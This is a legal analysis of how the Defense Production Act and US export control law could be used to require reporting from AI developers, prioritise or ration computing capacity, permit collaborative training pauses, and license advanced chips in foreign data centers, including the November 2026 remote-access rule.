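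Other wording in the statute also helps the government. The power "includes" industry studies, so it need not be limited to them. Congress also allowed the president to issue regulations and require people to keep records, both of which usually create continuing duties. Nothing in section 705 limits the power to defense contractors or to products designed for the military.

Past practice supports the government's position that its surveys can cover civilian products. In a letter to survey recipients, BIS said it had completed more than 60 industrial surveys and assessments since 1986. Baker lists rare earth elements, underwater acoustics and satellite imagery among their subjects. The Institute for Law & AI also cites a 2022 assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology, a largely commercial industry. These surveys have attracted little public controversy, and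 BIS received only two comments when it asked for them in 2015 on its current survey regulations.

The Trump administration uses the same power. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS began surveying about 500 companies in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), which draws on a Pentagon release, confirms that the survey rests on section 705. The survey covers capital spending, raw material supplies, software and how much companies use their machines. BIS could ask data center owners very similar questions. But the additive manufacturing survey has a clear military purpose, since the Pentagon wants to approve printed parts faster and buy more of them. An AI survey would be easier to defend in court if its purpose were equally specific.

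The Commerce Department published a survey of the AI industry in August 1994 (Charles, 1995, *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). The department sent questionnaires to companies and universities and estimated the world market for AI at about $900 million. The survey shows that officials saw AI as a defense industry 30 years ago. It does not show that section 705 covers AI, because the department did the work under two defense authorization acts, according to its own summary, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

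The bigger problem with the precedents is that each collected information only once, which is why the Institute for Law & AI considers Biden's demand for "ongoing" reports unusual. It also notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry. His objection does not bind a court, and Congress expressly approved industry studies in 2003. But studies normally end, unlike the ongoing reports Biden demanded.

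BIS could reduce this problem by sending a new survey every year, each with its own stated purpose. Section 705 does not limit how often it may ask. A judge might still regard annual surveys as a permanent reporting duty, but the government could at least show that it had considered each time what it needed and whether it already had the answers. Because BIS must check for existing data, developers could resist some questions. Ball and Frazier note that the leading laboratories already voluntarily let another part of the Commerce Department test their models, so a company might argue that the department has the test results.

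How a court would rule is uncertain, partly because few cases exist. Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the DPA outside its provisions on foreign investment, and most of the leading decisions date from the 1950s. Baker also called the section clearly written and its authority strong, and predicted in 2021 that officials could use it to track AI research and anticipate breakthroughs. Baker expected this use to be controversial and thought Congress should settle any dispute by amending the act. Under the current text, the government would probably win a lawsuit over a survey of chips, data centers and security. It has a reasonable argument for requiring quarterly reports on the same subjects, and a weaker one for asking open-ended questions about safety. Companies could also raise free speech objections to any of these demands.

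### What a reporting duty cannot do

Biden's order required developers to report the results of any red-team tests they had done, but it did not require them to run tests. A company that had done none could have said so and released its model the next day. A company with alarming results could also have released its model, because the order set no minimum standard for results and section 705 gives BIS no power to approve or reject a product. BIS also could not have used the section to delay a training run or close a data center, whatever the reports contained.

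The power to require records comes closest to regulating how developers work. Officials could probably make a company log the compute used in each training run, because the company would need that log to report accurately. Requiring the company to test its model for hacking ability would be different, because it would demand new work on the product itself.

Section 705 allows officials to inspect "premises or property", which seems to let them check a company's reports by visiting a data center and counting its chips. It is less clear that they could demand a copy of a model and run their own tests. The model's weights might count as property or a record, but Ball and Frazier think that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any DPA power. Inspecting a company's equipment is also less intrusive than taking its most valuable asset.

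Because of the confidentiality rules, customers and outside researchers would not normally see the reports, so a company with poor security would face little public pressure to improve. The government would learn about security problems, but section 705 gives it no power to make companies fix them. Officials would need to persuade companies to act or find another legal power.

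## Whether the Defense Production Act can order companies to change how they use computing power

Title I of the DPA lets officials give companies orders, while section 705 only lets them collect information. The government can clearly use Title I to get computing time ahead of other customers, and in a severe shortage it might be able to ration chips among companies. The statute does not support ordering a company to stop a training run out of concern that the finished model might be dangerous, although the wording of one Commerce Department rule seems to cover such an order.

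### How a rated order works

The main provision is section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code. It lets the president require a company to perform a contract ahead of its others if the president considers that contract necessary or appropriate for national defense. To secure this priority, the president may require anyone capable of performing the contract to accept it. Employment contracts are exempt, so officials could not use the section to force engineers to work. The section also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities under the same broad standard, and set the "conditions" for doing so.

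Departments that use these powers must publish rules for them. Under Commerce's rules, a rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying it for national defense use. An order missing any of these is an ordinary order. A company that delays other customers to fill such an order has no protection against their claims, according to the Department of Commerce's *Step-by-Step Guide* (2025).

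The two ratings are DX, for the most urgent defense needs, and DO. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over commercial orders. Baker reports that the Pentagon places about 300,000 DO orders a year. A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though in an emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours.

If a supplier cannot deliver on time, it must offer the earliest date it can, and existing commercial bookings are no excuse. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), it may also turn down a rated order if:

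- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform
- it has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the federal government
- filling the order would violate another Commerce order under the DPA or certain related laws

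These grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove one by issuing an instruction. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow the order.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, willfully disobeying an order is a crime with the same maximum fine and prison term as willfully refusing a BIS survey. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce the order. A company that obeys has a defense against damages and penalties even if a court later finds the order invalid, although Baker thinks this defense does not cover tort claims, such as injury lawsuits. These provisions give companies good reason to comply with an order before challenging it in court.

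### Government orders for cloud capacity

The Defense Production Act applies most easily to orders that give the government priority for cloud computing. Cloud providers rent out chips, so an agency that wants 10,000 of them for three months would be ordering a service they already sell. The provider would have to accept the order and, if it had no spare capacity, displace commercial customers. It could not charge the agency more than it charges comparable customers. Rozenshtein notes that defense agencies regularly use priority-rated orders for software and IT services.

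Such an order could affect a frontier developer that never receives one, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 rented H100 chips, enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the government takes 40,000 of them at the start, the run will take

29 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 48 days.

The government would have to pay for the chips it used under rated orders. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 40,000 chips would cost about $1.9 million a day. Officials would also need a defense program that could use them. Rated orders are therefore an expensive way to slow a developer down, and the developer could rent more chips elsewhere.

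Rated orders are less useful against a company that trains on its own chips and rents none of them out, because it can rely on the own-use exception. A company that has rented out some capacity in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the amount or the share it rented out, whichever is greater. If it rented out 5,000 of its 50,000 chips last year and now owns 200,000, the share is 10%, so it would apparently have to make 20,000 available.

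A supplier that needs parts from American companies to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to them. A cloud provider that needed more servers to fill a rated order could therefore move ahead of Nvidia's other customers. However, the rules do not apply outside the United States, so the rating would not give Nvidia priority at the Taiwanese factories that make most of its advanced chips.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

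In February 2026 the Pentagon sought more than priority over other customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

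Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that removing the limits would not change the product, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same. It could also rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Unless Commerce directed otherwise, its rules would help Anthropic, since they let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, and the Pentagon had already bought Claude on those terms.

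The dispute would then depend on whether the statute lets officials demand something a company does not normally sell. Baker, a former military appeals judge, concluded in 2021 that section 101 can be read either way. Requiring "performance under contracts" suggests that a contract already exists, while requiring "acceptance" suggests that officials can impose a new one. Federal emergency agencies take the broader view. During the pandemic, officials seem to have settled the question case by case, and Ford and General Motors made ventilators in partnership with companies that already produced them. Baker thought that if Congress wanted to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, it should say so clearly.

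Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". That seems right for a demand to drop contract terms. The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to support one of those attempts, but the FBI was relying on a general procedural law, whereas the DPA expressly gives the government power to compel companies.

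Bullock expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order. The deadline passed without a DPA order. Anthropic refused the terms, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which led to a lawsuit. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that calling Anthropic a risk was hard to reconcile with claiming that national defense depended on its technology. The episode left the meaning of section 101 unresolved.

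### Rationing chips and cluster time

During the Korean War, the government used its allocation power to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. It has rarely used the power since. Baker found almost no examples, while Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as one. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide what "conditions" the president may attach to an allocation.

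In 1953 Congress generally ended the government's control of the civilian market under the DPA, except in serious shortages. To control the general distribution of a material there, the president must now make two findings:

1. The material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the material's normal distribution in the civilian market so much that it causes appreciable hardship.

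President Trump made these findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020 and let the health secretary allocate those supplies. The statute requires the findings only for controlling a material's general distribution, so an ordinary rated order for cloud time does not need them. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes them as a condition for using Title I in general.

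*Allocation Actions*, part of the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the department use allocation only when rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. The department must first write a plan that describes the shortage, sets start and end dates, and assesses the effect on civilian buyers. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and cannot make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

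The most defensible use for AI would be a "set-aside", which makes suppliers reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. In a war, for example, Commerce might require every large cloud provider to keep 10% of its chips free for the military. The Act's text plainly covers services and facilities, and the order would serve the purpose Congress intended.

Dividing chips among private developers is harder to justify. Officials could reasonably call advanced chips scarce, but the second finding requires a conflict between military and civilian needs. Unless the military needed a large share of the country's AI chips, rated orders would probably meet its needs. The government might try to avoid the findings by arguing that they apply only to a "material", whereas rented computing time is a service. This argument is not very strong, because the act's definition of materials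 includes services ancillary to their use.

An administration might also want to reserve chips for developers that pass a safety review, and it could present the review as one of the "conditions" the president may set. A court might accept this if the military needed those developers' models and chips were scarce. Without a shortage, the allocation would in effect be a licensing system. Commerce could remove some of the obstacles by rewriting its own rules, but it would still have to show that the allocation promoted national defense.

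### Stopping or capping a training run

Commerce's rules contain two kinds of allocation order that seem to allow limits on training. A "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using selected materials, services or facilities. An "allotment" sets the maximum quantity of a resource that a company may devote to a specific use. Read alone, these definitions might suggest that Commerce could order a developer to shut down a training run or limit it to 10²⁶ operations.

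But these are ways of carrying out an allocation, and the department can allocate a resource only when supply is too short for defense needs or when rated orders would severely disrupt the economy. If officials stopped a training run on 100,000 chips and left them idle, they would supply nothing to the military or anyone else. Their order would address concerns about the model rather than a shortage of chips.

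The act has always involved some restraint. A government that sends copper to munitions factories leaves less for other manufacturers and may have to tell some of them to stop using it, but this frees up copper for a purpose the government considers more important. An order to stop training has no such purpose if it is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing. Recent uses of the DPA have also been intended to increase production. For example, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump invoked the act in October 2026 over shortfalls in energy output.

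The government's best reply would be that the DPA's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A model that could disable power grids might threaten national defense, so stopping its development would promote national defense. The statute is broad enough for a government lawyer to make this argument. However, the statute grants a power to "allocate", and it is unclear what an order to leave chips idle would allocate. The major questions doctrine would also make the argument harder to defend.

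A genuine allocation might lawfully stop a training run as a side effect. Suppose a cyberattack were spreading through hospitals and the government immediately needed a large cluster to find and repair software flaws. If rated orders could not supply enough chips, Commerce could plausibly direct a company to use its cluster for that work, which would pause any training there. The company could resume training when the directive ended, or sooner if it found other chips, so the government would not gain lasting control over training.

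### Agreements among developers

Developers might agree to limits that the government could not impose, but antitrust law makes this risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways for companies to work together, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and pausing development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from doing so, even where their fears are not well founded.

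Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead explains why this is the legally riskiest kind of cooperation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification. Even if a court weighed the benefits of a pause, it might not count safety as one, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damages it caused.

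The features that make a pause effective also increase its legal risk. If each developer decides separately to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but none of them can rely on the others to stop. A written promise with verification and penalties would solve that problem, but it would also give prosecutors strong evidence of an agreement.

Section 708 of the DPA offers a defense to companies that follow its procedure. The text in the U.S. Code normally requires these steps:

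1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. A Senate-confirmed official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, and gets the attorney general's approval to consult industry.
3. Government and industry develop the agreement at meetings that the official or another presidential designee chairs. Representatives of the attorney general and the FTC take part, and the government keeps a full transcript.
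4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose in a way that harms competition less.

An agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it, and they can change or end it at any time. A company that uses an agreement as a defense in court must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement's scope. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

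Congress limited the protection in 1975 by taking away the president's power to grant complete immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The defense covers federal antitrust laws and similar state laws, but probably not state consumer protection laws.

The government published a draft agreement on medical supplies in May 2020 and put it in place that August. In June 2026 the Pentagon turned to section 708 for munitions. Trump's June 11 memorandum found a possible "direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, wanted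 suppliers to discuss shared problems and "essentially collude" to clear bottlenecks and make more weapons.

AI developers could probably use the same procedure to share warnings about cyberattacks, stolen model weights or dangerous capabilities. They could also plausibly pool computing power to test models that the military uses. These activities would help keep a defense supplier operating and would restrict competition very little.

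It is less clear that section 708 covers an agreement to cap training runs. The section's title mentions preparedness programs and the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the FTC describes such agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems. But the operative text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", not that it address a shortage or increase output. If the president found that unrestrained development threatened critical infrastructure, and the attorney general accepted that a weaker agreement would not work, the developers would have a serious argument that section 708 covers the cap.

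Section 708 therefore gives more support to a cap on training than Title I does, but only for companies that agree to it. It would not protect them from foreign competition authorities or stop a Chinese company from continuing to train models. They would also have to trust the administration supervising them, since it could immediately end their protection for future conduct.

### The bill to confine Title I

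The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new conditions could restrict the president's discretion. They might also complicate the Pentagon's routine orders, because each order would apparently have to help address a declared emergency or disaster.

The restriction might be weaker for AI than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency alone and many declarations stay in force for years. A later president might cite the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden used for his cloud rules, to justify ordering cloud capacity for cyber defense. That emergency would be harder to connect to a contract dispute like the one with Anthropic, and a judge could ask how the order addressed the emergency.

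The conditions apply only to Title I, so industry surveys and voluntary agreements would not be limited to emergencies. The bill would also extend the DPA's expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House committee approved it in April, but it has not become law, and in September Congress passed only a short extension of the existing act. Another extension would leave the president's broad discretion under Title I intact unless lawmakers add the bill's conditions to a year-end package.

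## How far export control law reaches chips and the data centers that hold them

Export control law lets officials set conditions on how a data center operates, but only if the data center is abroad. The DPA generally does not allow such conditions. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department can block the export of advanced chips to a foreign buyer, or allow it subject to conditions on the buyer's security, its customers and what happens to the models it trains. Since November 2026, the department has required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

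### When a chip needs a license

Besides exports, ECRA covers reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which give it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. The most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090.

BIS rates chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). This multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 at 16-bit precision the score is about

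1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

A chip's TPP score hardly changes at 8-bit precision, because its extra speed offsets the shorter numbers. TPP therefore avoids most of the ambiguity about precision in Biden's reporting thresholds. Chips that score 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area, are in the most tightly controlled part of the list.

Whether a listed chip needs a license depends on where it is going, who will own or use it, and what they will use it for. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), including China. A sale to a buyer in a friendly country may still need a license if the buyer's parent company is Chinese. Controls on use often depend on the seller's "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller that ignores obvious warning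 signs can therefore break the rules without knowing for certain what the buyer plans.

BIS and other agencies review companies' license applications under a published policy. They normally refuse if the policy is a "presumption of denial", but if it calls for case-by-case review, they weigh the facts and the applicant has a realistic chance of approval.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to specified foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and ships from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a US export license. BIS has repeatedly extended its jurisdiction, most notably in December 2024, when it brought in more foreign-made items and added controls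 on the fast memory used with AI chips (Covington, 2024).

ECRA also lets the government restrict what Americans do, anywhere in the world, to support foreign weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if no controlled item moves. An American engineer who helped a foreign intelligence agency train a model could need a license. BIS has similarly limited support for advanced chip factories in China. It refined those limits in October 2023 to avoid unintended effects on other business, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These restrictions are not a general ban on helping foreign companies with AI, and the factory rules do not cover work in data centers.

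### License conditions as a form of oversight

A company that needs a license has a strong reason to accept whatever conditions come with it. BIS used this leverage in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must meet the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

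- **Supply:** The sale must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity needed for such orders.
- **Volume:** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total computing power of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications before it leaves the country. The lab may test a sample from each batch.
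- **Customer checks:** The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must describe those procedures and the buyer's physical security to BIS.
- **Remote users:** The exporter must list the intended cloud customers that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there.

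If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, the volume cap would let it send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The count starts from when American customers first received the chip, so the cap rises with domestic sales.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so an exporter that wants case-by-case review must first bring the chips to the United States for testing. BIS can also withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the lab then lose case-by-case review until they find another, so officials can quickly hold up shipments.

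Some of the conditions cover what a customer makes with the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will, without BIS authorization, transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to new users not disclosed in the application. The buyer and its cloud customers also must not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. The government could not easily impose either restriction on an American data center under the DPA.

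The laboratory tests only the chip's speed, memory and connections. Nobody has to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the policy sets no limit on the size of a training run. BIS could probably make reporting large runs a license condition too, since it already requires information about remote users and controls the transfer of weights. Compliance is hard to verify, because the exporter collects most of its information from a buyer in China, where American inspectors have limited access. BIS has the most leverage before the chips ship, and afterwards its leverage depends largely on whether the buyer wants to purchase more.

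### The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide design

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Compliance with most of the rule was due to begin that May.

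*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed 2026), an investor newsletter, describes the rule's three tiers. A small group of close allies could get chips with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. More than 120 countries in between faced national caps. The standard cap for each country was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027.

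A data center operator could avoid the ordinary limits by becoming a "validated end user", a status that BIS granted in return for security commitments. The baseline security obligations were to apply from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to give companies and countries that accepted safety and security measures access to the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them. American cloud companies would also have been limited in how much of their computing power they could place outside the closest allies.

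The rule also added model weights to the control list. Exporters would have needed a license to send the weights of certain closed models, whose weights are not published, to much of the world. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden had used for domestic reporting. A related provision covered some models trained abroad on American chips.

This rule is the most ambitious use of ECRA for AI so far. It would have made access to American chips depend on how well a data center protected the models inside it, which is close to a security standard for the industry. But it set no such standard for companies that trained and used their models only in the United States. No court ruled on its legality, because the government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule is good evidence of what BIS lawyers thought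 ECRA allowed, but much weaker evidence that a judge would have agreed.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new section of the regulations. When the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule's new licensing system, some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

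Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the license requirement had always remained in force and that it applies to "all destinations outside the United States".

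BIS added that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance does not define "bona fide". An operator with a Chinese parent and a doubtful purchase record therefore could not be sure that it qualified.

The guidance covered companies that buy chips, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud provider with no Chinese owner.

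### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of that gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A recent executive order made "super intelligence" the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence." *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce relied on ECRA to issue the rule without advance notice or comment.

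The core of the rule is a new control on end use. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip abroad if it knows the chip is for a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers direct and indirect access, so a data center cannot avoid the control by selling through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

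"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For H100s, that is about

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

A data center would need at most 300 of the newer GB300 chips to reach the threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 750 H100s would take more than 11 months to train a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is less than 1% of the cluster size in Biden's reporting order, so it covers many customers that are far from training a frontier model.

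BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. This makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster from several small rentals. A Chinese company that wanted only to run finished models could more easily spread its work over unconnected sites, each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to affected customers separate from the rest. It calls the threshold and how sites are added up key issues for public comment.

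The control also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the operator or another party to the transfer needs a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A company also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product. Export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American parts, but a seller cannot use that exemption if it knows of a prohibited use.

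Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Exporters and data centers must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

#### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted to prohibited buyers. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

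Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if the supplier files reports. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can thus expand in Malaysia if its supplier files the reports, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a license. BIS will regularly learn from the reports where American companies place chips in the five countries. It proposed ongoing reports under the DPA in 2024 but never got them. Here it can require reports as a condition of avoiding a license, though they cover hardware shipped abroad and not training runs.

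American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the exemption does not let them supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, because the end-use control applies separately.

#### Other exceptions and changes

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, do not trigger the remote-access license requirement. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be difficult to police because the same chips can rank videos and, hours later, train a language model. An operator would need to know what its customer was running. A 30-day grace period also protects some shipments that were already in transit when the rule took effect.

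Finally, the rule makes it harder to get advanced chips made to order. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they have specified grounds to think otherwise. BIS reduced those grounds for designers located in, or owned from, countries where the chips would need a license. Without this change, a Chinese designer that could no longer rent advanced chips might have had a foreign factory make them.

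### Whether the rule regulates remote access or the chip

BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. In January 2009 it said in an advisory opinion that providing computational capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations, and in 2014 it confirmed that view. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS applied similar reasoning to software. A company could let foreigners use commercial software on an American server without "exporting" it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

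These opinions fit the ordinary meaning of the words. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Singapore, the chip stays in Singapore while the company sends it data and gets back results. Wiley concludes that the November rule materially narrows the older position but does not entirely overturn it.

The rule avoids a direct conflict by regulating the chip. BIS can argue that the earlier shipment of the chip to Singapore was an export, and that the government may refuse to allow shipments for uses it considers dangerous, without calling the rental itself an export. Controls on end use have been part of export law for decades, and the legal argument for applying one to a new shipment is strong. ECRA lets the government require licenses for exports and take "any other action necessary" to carry out the act, if no other law prohibits it.

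The argument is less secure for chips that a data center already owns. BIS relies on the idea that a new use can be an in-country transfer even if the chip never moves. That seems reasonable if an operator hands a whole building to a Chinese company. It is more debatable if the operator adds another cloud customer, because it is still renting out computing power. The operator could cite the 2009 opinion and argue that neither its business nor the chips' use has changed. BIS could answer that a machine training models for a Chinese company has a different end use from one serving a local bank.

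The hardest case is a data center that was already serving Chinese companies when the rule came out. If it keeps serving them, there may be no new export, reexport or transfer to license. This may explain why the penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is "future export restrictions" instead of a fine for the rental. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. The threat may work even if those assertions are wrong, since a data center that expects to buy more American chips cannot easily risk losing access to them.

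In practice, the rule regulates remote access for most large foreign data centers. The legal difference still matters for operators that use only Chinese-made chips, which American law would not ordinarily cover, and for those with no plans to buy more American hardware. It matters most for data centers inside the United States. BIS describes the control as covering data centers "wherever located" in one passage and "overseas" data centers in another. But the license requirement depends on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to be outside the rule. IEEPA, which the Biden administration used to propose customer identification rules for cloud providers, offers a separate way to regulate such rentals.

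The pending Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access within ECRA. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. If it became law, BIS could require a license for a foreign customer's remote use of a controlled chip in Virginia, without tying the restriction to the movement of a chip. Opponents of the November rule can argue that Congress would not need the bill if ECRA already covered remote access. The government can reply that the rule controls chips, as ECRA has always allowed, and that the bill would add a broader power. The government's argument seems stronger for new shipments, while the opponents' seems stronger for rentals that involve no shipment or transfer.

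### Training at home on chips bought at home

Suppose an American company buys 100,000 GB300 chips for a data center in Texas and trains a frontier model there with American staff. Bringing the chips into the United States is an import, even if they come from Taiwan, and the company has exported nothing. BIS therefore cannot use its chip controls to demand a report on the training run, inspect the data center's security or make the company stop, even if officials think the finished model would be dangerous.

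The same limit applies if the buyer has a Chinese parent company. The May guidance covers chips going to destinations outside the United States, so buying them for use in Texas does not by itself require an export license. The company would need a license if it later sent the chips abroad. The deemed export rules could also apply if it shared controlled technology with foreign employees. Commerce relied on export law for its June order to Anthropic.

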